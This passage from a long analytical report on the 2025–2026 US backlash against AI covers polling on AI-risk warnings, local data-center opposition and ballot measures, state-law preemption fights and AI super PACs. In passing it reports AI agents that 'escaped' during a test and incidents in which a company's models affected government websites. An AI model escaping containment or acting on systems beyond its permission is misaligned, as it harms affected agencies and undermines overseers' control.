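That last point is persuasive. An account of agents that "escaped" can easily leave out the managers who approved the test. The claim that company leaders are the main source of the alarm is weaker, because many independent researchers are also alarmed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The regulations Amodei proposes would cost a small competitor proportionally more than they would cost Anthropic, so he could be sincere in proposing them and still protect the company's position.

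Others blame the alarmists and the journalists who amplify them. Sharp accepts that AI leaders may be sincere but calls their talk "ridiculous and irresponsible." He points out that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, too dangerous to release. He thinks people busy with jobs and families hear each ominous claim without its qualifications and understandably become frightened. Researchers have tested part of this causal claim.

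### What frightening messages do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

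The experiments also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. The larger third study did not reproduce this result. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence against the idea that the warnings make readers worry less about other harms, though it can't show whether they reduce the attention newspapers or legislatures give to other subjects.

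Longer texts may have stronger effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans answer questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. A shift toward a more negative view of AI's effect on society fit the data about 147,000 times better than no shift, and a decline in confidence in safety testing fit about 37 times better than no change. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change. Views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, which is surprising given that the articles were about catastrophic risks.

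*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, and those least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. But the study had no control group, the attendees had chosen to be there, and an audience with a median estimate of 50% before the talk is far from typical.

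These studies show that warnings can make people more worried about AI, at least for an hour. None followed participants for weeks, when other news would compete for their attention. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people would support or sign a petition, but the results they discuss concern beliefs, so it is unclear whether the fear leads anyone to act. Warnings can also affect a few people strongly without changing the average much. The man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had written a manifesto about AI's existential threat, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*.

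### A threat without a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to change behavior. Much of the research concerns health campaigns, which can pair the threat with a remedy, such as a vaccine or a way to quit smoking. Theories of fear appeals generally predict that people who feel able to act will address the danger, while people who feel helpless may deny or avoid their fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found a modest average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behavior. Messages worked better when they told people what they could do. The paper found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, so a warning with no remedy seems more likely to have a weak effect than to backfire.

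Most warnings about AI offer the public no remedy. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, says that governments lack the tools to slow development and that each company feels unable to stop alone. Nobody has tested AI warnings with and without a remedy on a large scale, but one experiment on a milder danger comes close. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied 500 people considering health advice from chatbots. Those who received structured messages about the risks trusted the chatbots less, scoring 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 for the rest, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, but they were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

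Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want a public campaign for regulation, tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to find which would move people to act. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that extinction did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives.

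These findings help explain why so many Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity don't treat it as a voting issue. Someone who fears a botnet run by AI agents has nothing to vote against, unlike people who live near a data center. Amodei's job forecast was closer to people's lives, but it came with few steps an individual worker could take.

### Did the warnings cause the fear?

If the warnings were the main cause of public concern, concern should have risen after each wave of them. The polls in the previous section allow a rough check of this.

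| Warnings | Opinion before | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and extinction statement, March and May 2023 | 38% more concerned than excited (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 50% more concerned than excited (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | 63% say AI is advancing too fast (February 2026) | 64% (October 2026, a different pollster) |

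Only the first wave of warnings coincided with a large rise, and millions of people first tried ChatGPT in the same months. The warnings may have contributed, but their effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's by timing alone. Later warnings reached an enormous audience but didn't change the averages much. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in search data through 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

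Job warnings are harder to dismiss. Young adults, the group Amodei's forecast most concerned, became much more worried between 2024 and 2026, but they were also looking for work in a weak job market. The New Republic attributes the public's anger partly to executives alternating between stories of extermination and unemployment while asking for hundreds of billions of dollars. But it gives at least as much weight to the cost of food, housing and electricity. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, forecasters expect household electricity rates to rise by up to 25% by 2030.

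VandeHei and Allen observed in September 2026 that the backlash had until then centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. Their list did not include extinction, which executives had been talking about for more than three years. The Hugging Face attack both alarmed the public and prompted several of the warnings that followed, so some of the fear that seems to come from those warnings is probably fear of the attack itself.

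The warnings therefore look like a minor cause of opposition to data centers and a more important cause of fear of catastrophe, which has so far led to much less organized action. They may also have indirectly harmed the companies by giving people who were already angry about a power bill another reason to distrust the company that sent it.

### How Washington responded

Coxon's resignation got the attention of both parties within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the technology needed guardrails.

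The warnings brought some voluntary measures but no legislation. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, thought agreement on federal rules was almost unimaginable that year and described President Trump as uninterested in either dystopian risks or public disdain. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The White House met AI executives at the end of September, and Amodei says it issued an accord recommending steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies.

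By October, lawmakers and staff in both parties were telling Axios that AI leaders had become a political liability and should "put a sock in it" (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans." Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary."

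Senator Moreno wants Amodei to stop frightening people, while Senator Murphy wants his party to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centers. If executives gave fewer warnings, that would satisfy Moreno but would not address Murphy's concerns.

Anthropic's other conduct made its warnings less credible. Amodei attended the White House meeting without mentioning safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on October 8 and published a blog post the next evening, a Friday. One official said the company was "hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as it had finished its reviews. The company then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed doing so. The bill defined a catastrophe as an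 incident causing at least 50 deaths. Anthropic's head of public affairs later retreated from parts of the bill.

### The cost of saying nothing

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should discuss grave dangers, disputes that advice, arguing that the larger a possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before discussing it. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a train crash is worth announcing, though the same chance of a delay is not.

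A developer who believes the danger is real has a stronger duty to speak about it than a bystander. VandeHei and Allen point out that AI companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, so outsiders may have no way to learn what those models can do unless the companies tell them. An executive who privately expected a catastrophe but publicly promised a helpful assistant would be deceiving customers, employees and neighbors about a risk they bear.

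Staying silent could also do AI companies more harm than warning the public. The BSE crisis, which followed years of official reassurance, seems to have left British shoppers with little faith in regulators' approval of Monsanto's soy. An AI company that hid its fears would face similar distrust after an accident, and its internal messages would be evidence in court. But a company that warns and keeps building must explain why it is racing to build AI at all, which VandeHei and Allen expect any listener to ask. Amodei's answer is that authoritarian states would otherwise get there first and that careful companies can make the technology safe. He may be right, but the public would have to trust the judgment of the same people who warned them of the danger.

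In October 2026 politicians criticized Anthropic for saying too much about future disasters and too little about incidents that had already happened. These complaints are compatible, because a company can report an incident promptly, with details of what failed and what it has changed, without also predicting the end of humanity. Officials can act on such reports, but the reports would not cover dangers that have yet to cause an incident. A developer still has to choose between alarming people about those dangers and keeping them uninformed.

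## Data centers and local opposition in the United States

A data center needs land, a large supply of electricity and, in most places, permission from officials who live near the people it will disturb. Opponents can therefore sometimes stop one at a single city board meeting.

### Peculiar, Missouri

In January 2024, Mayor Doug Stark of Peculiar, a city of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City, announced plans for a 504-acre technology park. The developer, Diode Ventures, put the cost at $1.5 billion, and its site plans included as many as seven data center buildings of 300,000 square feet each, according to Data Center Dynamics. To accommodate the project, the city changed its zoning code to allow data centers on light industrial land.

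Diode Ventures' *Harper Road Technology Park Updates* estimated that the project would bring the city $188 million and the school district $1.1 billion over 37 years, and create at least 100 permanent jobs. The city's share would be about $5 million a year, or roughly $850 per resident. Diode also promised that household bills would not include the cost of the campus's electrical equipment. But it had not submitted a development plan, and residents never learned which technology company would use the buildings. At a public gathering in August, the city administrator, Mickey Ary, confirmed that he and the mayor had signed nondisclosure agreements with Diode.

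Chad Buck, a wealthy homebuilder who lived nearby, led the opposition. The Press Herald reported that he and some neighbors visited Google's and Meta's data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska, and posted what they found in a Facebook group called Don't Dump Data on Peculiar. One resident, Stefanie Grunwald, had supported the project because she hoped it would pay for a better police station, but she changed her mind after reading the group's posts. Wendy Reigel, who had just helped drive another developer out of Chesterton, Indiana, sent 200 leftover yard signs. The group grew to nearly 1,000 members, equal to a sixth of the city's population, though Stark said many opponents lived outside the city limits.

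In *Peculiar Data Center*, a University of Michigan case study, Lewis (2026) reports that the company behind the project at first met with residents, sometimes in their homes. When that failed to win them over, it limited its talks to private meetings with the mayor and the city administrator. Residents then took their complaints to city meetings.

The aldermen, the city's elected legislators, had the power to decide. In August they voted unanimously to stop accepting or reviewing data center plans for 100 days (Bassett, 2024, *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*). In October the planning commission split 3–3 on whether to remove data centers from the zoning code, so the question went back to the aldermen without a recommendation. On October 21 the aldermen voted unanimously to remove them. Alderman Robert Wells said city staff had misled the board by comparing data centers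 to computer manufacturing and leaving out how much water and power they need. At the meeting, a woman who lived across the street from the site said that Ary had complained about her to her employer, a congressman, and Ary did not deny it (Bassett, *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*).

Timing probably mattered as much as numbers. Ledonne explained in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors* that because Diode had no approved plan, the aldermen could undo their earlier decision by deleting a definition from the code. Revoking permits after construction had begun would have been much harder, and even so early the aldermen went straight into a closed session to discuss litigation. Diode lost the site but was developing at least three other campuses around Kansas City. The town went without the project's money, which Stark had wanted for roads, parks and a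 police station.

Lewis suggests that poorer towns and communities of color may have less success than Peculiar, which is largely white and middle-class. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the lack of public oversight and the pollution from a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

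### How much has opposition stopped?

The most widely quoted national figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, an AI security company. It tracks opposition groups, petitions, lawsuits and local restrictions, and adds up the publicly disclosed values of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It gives away short summaries and sells the details in reports such as its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025), which cost $2,500. The likely buyers are developers and investors worried about political risk, so a large total helps sell the reports, although the project describes its work as objective and nonpartisan.

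Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, close to the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gave a much lower figure for the second quarter. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) cites a count by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, which found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion.

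| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Dozens | $152 billion or $156 billion (it gives both) |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
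| July–September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Journalists often conflate blocked and delayed projects, as in the headline of The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026). A blocked project must be moved or cancelled, while a delayed one may just open six months late. A project with a long delay could also be counted in more than one quarter's total. Relae counted 16 cancellations, compared with the 45 and 75 disruptions Data Center Watch counted in the two previous quarters. This suggests that most of the disruptions Data Center Watch counts are delays, although the two trackers may not follow the same projects.

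Both trackers also have to decide that opposition was the cause. A developer that can't find a customer or enough electricity may withdraw just after a noisy public meeting, and an outsider would have trouble telling this apart from a defeat. (Johnson's article gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for billion.)

The share of all planned data center investment that opposition has stopped is unknown, but it is probably well below half. TechSpot reports that the projects disrupted in the second quarter of 2026 made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. This overstates the problem if, as seems likely, a group looking for opposition finds contested projects first. The $130 billion in blocked and delayed projects equals 18% of the $725 billion in capital spending that the largest US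 technology companies planned for 2026, most of it on data centers, according to Fortune (2026). The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the $725 billion is one year's budget for a few companies, while a project's announced value covers several years of spending and the project may belong to a developer outside that group.

Opposition has grown partly because more data centers are being built. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, told S&P Global that opposition would probably keep growing as long as construction did. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups more than doubled in early 2026, from 396 to 833. It had reached only 843 by the end of June. By then the campaigns were no longer purely local. More than 500,000 people, most of whom probably live far from the site, signed one petition against a project in Tennessee.

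### Opinion turned against the buildings

Americans' views of data centers have changed far more quickly than their views of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes a national survey of 1,320 adult citizens conducted from mid-June to mid-July. It found that 61% opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). Majorities in both parties opposed local data centers, and opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%.

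Heatmap, a climate and energy news company, has found an even steeper change. In its first survey, 43% of Americans favored a data center near their homes and 42% opposed one. Nine months later 71% were opposed, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 75% of 2,045 registered voters were opposed in August 2026.

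Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI companies, got a very different result from other pollsters. Its May survey of 6,872 registered voters found 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% opposed. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* notes that the firm recruited people from online panels and oversampled five states with current projects, but neither fact obviously explains so large a gap. Annenberg's 61% is the safest single figure, because its sample was nationally representative and people could say they had no view either way. Even in Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one.

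Milltown's best-known finding is that only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home, though some may live near one without knowing it. The figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for supporters, since most Americans of any opinion have no data center nearby. A more useful survey, by Pew in April, found that living near an existing or planned site made little difference to people's views. Together, the polls suggest that many people oppose data centers because of what they have read or heard rather than any trouble they have had with one.

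The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, which regards data centers as vital to American security, ran a randomized experiment to test whether people who vote against data centers are really voting against AI. The experiment compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. The institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three on their own drawbacks and benefits, but respond to a proposed data center by judging the AI industry.

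Annenberg's results suggest that opposition to data centers does not mainly reflect people's opinion of AI. Opposition jumped while opinion of AI stayed the same. Frequent AI users were also almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who had not used AI in the past month (60% versus 64%), even though a much smaller share of them expected AI to harm the country (29% versus 54%).

Both explanations could be partly right. Distrust of the industry was already widespread by 2025, and it may have made people ready to believe the worst about data centers. But it can't explain why opposition rose so much in a few months of 2026. Rising electricity bills and news of other towns' fights are more likely explanations.

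### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters favored restricting data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) matches Ballotpedia's count of 41 measures in ten states, but other counts differ. Rogelberg and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* give 45 measures, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives thirteen states. Ruddock's number probably includes states that voted on other dates. Voters decided six measures earlier in the year, all against data centers, and Ballotpedia listed three more for December, in Arkansas and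 North Dakota. Ballotpedia's count is the best one to use because it lists every type of measure and the list adds up to the total.

| What voters did | Measures | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | No data centers |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | No large data centers, or none outside narrow exceptions |
| Approved moratoriums | 3 | No development for six months |
| Refused to open particular land to data centers | 5 | The existing zoning stays |
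| Zoned land that had no zoning | 2 | A developer needs a site zoned for a suitable use |
| Required voter approval | 2 | Large projects must win a local vote |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Developers who want certain tax breaks must provide them |
| Rejected a village's terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | The terms lapse |
| Answered advisory questions | 9 | None |

Half of the 40 results ban or pause at least some data centers, and nine are nonbinding, including all seven in Illinois. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Several of its partial bans apply to data centers using more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 homes use on average. These bans allow small data centers but not the kind that trains AI models.

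Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in local ballot measures sided against development. But the towns that voted were not typical, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, in places where opponents had already organized and collected signatures. Some towns had no proposed project and acted in advance after watching their neighbors. A ban of that kind removes only a possible site. By August, more than 530 of the country's roughly 39,000 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, but developers can't use most of the others because few places have enough spare electricity.

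Several local governments blocked or avoided public votes on data centers. In Independence, Missouri, officials refused a petition for a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, and a judge upheld the refusal in March 2026. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* also reports that the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, opponents considered a data center ordinance too weak, and the council repealed it rather than put it to a public vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

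Legislators in 14 states, from both parties, also proposed statewide moratoriums in the first quarter of 2026. Maine came close to adopting the first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. The pause in Texas was more surprising because its governor, Greg Abbott, had signed the 2017 law that overrode Austin's rules for Uber. In November, voters in Texas, Georgia and Maine elected governors who had called for pauses. Pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts, had spent millions on the campaign.

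### Secrecy or electricity bills

Developers and officials have given residents several reasons to feel that they were not consulted. Besides the nondisclosure agreements, some zoning codes let companies build "by right," so officials must approve any project that meets the written rules and need not hold a public hearing. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* reports that opponents challenged by-right development in several states. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved a $6 billion data center on March 30, 2026, in front of hundreds of residents who had come to oppose it. KRPS (2026) reported that some of them alleged that officials had met the developer without the public's knowledge. A week later, voters removed half the council, according to Gizmodo's *Missouri Town Council Approves Data Center*.

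Coercion of this kind does not seem to be the main cause of opposition, judging by the reasons opponents give. In April 2026 Gallup (2026) asked people an open-ended question about their reasons. According to Semafor's summary, half of opponents mentioned the drain on resources such as water and energy, 22% mentioned quality of life, and one in five mentioned higher costs. Secrecy is not among these leading answers, but most respondents were considering a hypothetical project, so they had no actual secrecy to object to.

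Evidence from individual towns is mixed. In Chesterton, Reigel heard about the plan early enough to hold a public meeting and lobby the town council, and the developer withdrew within the month. Advance notice gave residents time to defeat the project instead of winning their acceptance. In Harwood, voters sided with the developer even though it had begun the project in secret. Secrecy did draw some people into local politics. Bobby Riley, a lifelong resident of Peculiar, first took part when he decided the city was hiding something, though he also worried about water pressure and power bills.

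The most likely explanation is that bills, water, noise and house prices create most of the opposition, and secrecy makes it angrier and directs it at officials. The aldermen in Peculiar turned against their own staff, and the council members in Festus lost their seats. A proper test would compare openly announced projects with similar ones that developers kept quiet. Reigel's complaint suggests there may be many quiet projects. She said residents often find out days before the hearing, and "it's just not enough time to fight it."

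A state or federal law overriding local zoning would be the most coercive step available, and probably the most provocative. A poll for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, found overwhelming support for giving residents a binding vote on local data centers and for making data centers pay their full electricity costs, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). In a University of Michigan survey of Michigan local governments, 74% of officials who responded thought most of their residents would oppose a large data center, and 2% thought most would support one, according to CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*.

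### What the companies changed

Companies have responded mostly by improving their terms. Amazon and Microsoft decided to give up nondisclosure agreements, and Google promised to return more water than it consumes at its sites by 2030, modernize water systems in neighboring communities and publish its water use every year. Local governments have also won concessions on individual projects. The City of St. Louis, which already had 12 data centers, approved another with conditions on noise, power and water, and negotiated a community benefits agreement. Buck said that people in Peculiar would probably have accepted a data center "if they're done correctly," so a similar offer might have worked there if made at the start.

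Better terms may not be enough to gain support for data centers now that opinion has hardened. The National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults what it would take to gain their support, and concluded that support would be "costly and scarce." TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that some developers are suing over local resistance and have begun to win.

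Local opposition has not yet reduced data center construction in the country as a whole. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* (October 2026) reports delays and moratoriums but finds that developers are still starting more and more projects. Finishing them is harder, and up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could be late, according to Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026). Protest is only one possible reason, since builders also face a severe labor shortage.

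Construction starts lag behind opposition, however. A project that breaks ground in October 2026 usually got its permits months earlier, before much of the rise in opposition and before any of the November bans. If local vetoes are going to slow the whole industry, the first clear sign should appear in 2027 construction starts.

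## The AI industry's campaign against regulation

Towns can refuse a data center, but most American rules on AI models come from the states, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Uber got states to overrule hostile cities, and since 2025 much of the AI industry has similarly tried to get the federal government to overrule the states. Some of the industry's richest investors and executives have put money into elections to support this effort, but it had not succeeded by December 2026.

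### The attempts to override state laws

The ten-year moratorium on state AI rules reached the Senate in June 2025 as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In this version, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive their share of $42 billion in federal broadband funding. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also supported it, according to *Silicon Valley is pouring millions into pro-AI PACs to sway midterms*. Anthropic did not, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that June that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so fast.

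Opposition to the moratorium came largely from people who would have lost power. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the bill's Democratic opponents, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among those opposed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on child safety, negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with its sponsor, Ted Cruz. Inside Privacy reports that the deal collapsed during the all-night session. On July 1, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

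The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the measure, because they had little reason to keep supporting one that was about to lose. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote is also weak evidence of public anger, since few Americans named technology that year when pollsters asked about the country's problems. State officials, who were well organized and had allies in both parties, were mostly responsible for the measure's defeat.

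Republicans then failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it again threatened some states' broadband money. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had supported the moratorium, promoted the order. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has made that argument against every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's AI law has become the test case in court.

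In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for only three years and, in return, required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates attacked the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

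By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do," but his party loses control of both chambers in January. The argument has also shifted to what would replace the state laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu described disapproval in both parties of "preempting with nothing," which leaves room for a law that replaces state rules with federal ones. Anthropic's safety bill, proposed in October, would have overridden state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. A ban on state rules with nothing to replace them now looks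 unlikely, but a federal law that combines preemption with safety requirements is a real possibility.

### Subpoenas to nonprofit groups

OpenAI also put legal pressure on its critics. In 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to become a more conventional company. During the case it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said a sheriff's deputy brought one to his home at dinnertime. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

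Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether Musk was involved, and called such requests a normal part of litigation. Encode said Musk did not fund it. Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding, but less well for the demand for messages about a state bill or the subpoena to the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had not joined the lawsuit. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a handful of staff can hardly afford the lawyers it needs to answer a subpoena. The visible consequences for OpenAI were bad publicity and public criticism from Joshua Achiam, one of its senior employees. California still enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

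### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by about $100 million. They modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) writes that Fairshake's campaign probably frightened many other candidates away from regulating cryptocurrency. Leading the Future wants one set of national AI rules that overrides state laws.

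Public First, a rival network, followed that November. It favors stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to preempt state laws. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million by August 2026. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. But in the second quarter of 2026 alone, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's arm for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The restriction distances Anthropic from this election spending less than it seems to, because a large gift for educating the public lets a nonprofit use more of its other donations for campaigning. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

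The two networks disagree less than they appear to in their advertising. Both support some rules, particularly to protect children. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Both networks backed Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida.

Other companies concentrated on the states. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, and Meta and Google together set up a $10 million fund for California's legislative races. Some employees opposed their bosses' side. Current and former OpenAI staff gave money to Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future.

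### Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the weakened law but still campaigned against Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version.

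It spent about $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $13.1 million for him, and other AI-focused groups brought the total on his side to almost $19 million. On June 23, 2026, Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote.

Bores lost even though AI groups spent more than twice as much for him as against him. The attacks may have cost him a close election, but Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, and the winning congressional candidate held much the same views on AI as Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg,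 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

The case for a backlash comes mainly from Calvin, whose group campaigns for the kind of law Bores wrote. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and lost by only a few thousand votes. The attacks certainly made Bores better known, but he also had $19 million of favorable advertising, which could have produced much of the same rise. A survey by Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen faster in importance than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39.

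Winning the seat may not have been the main purpose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to see what happens to legislators who regulate AI without the industry's agreement, and Public First wanted to show that such legislators could count on help. The signal didn't deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who kept promoting an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He criticized AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. Legislators who were deterred from writing a bill would be much harder to identify.

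### The November results

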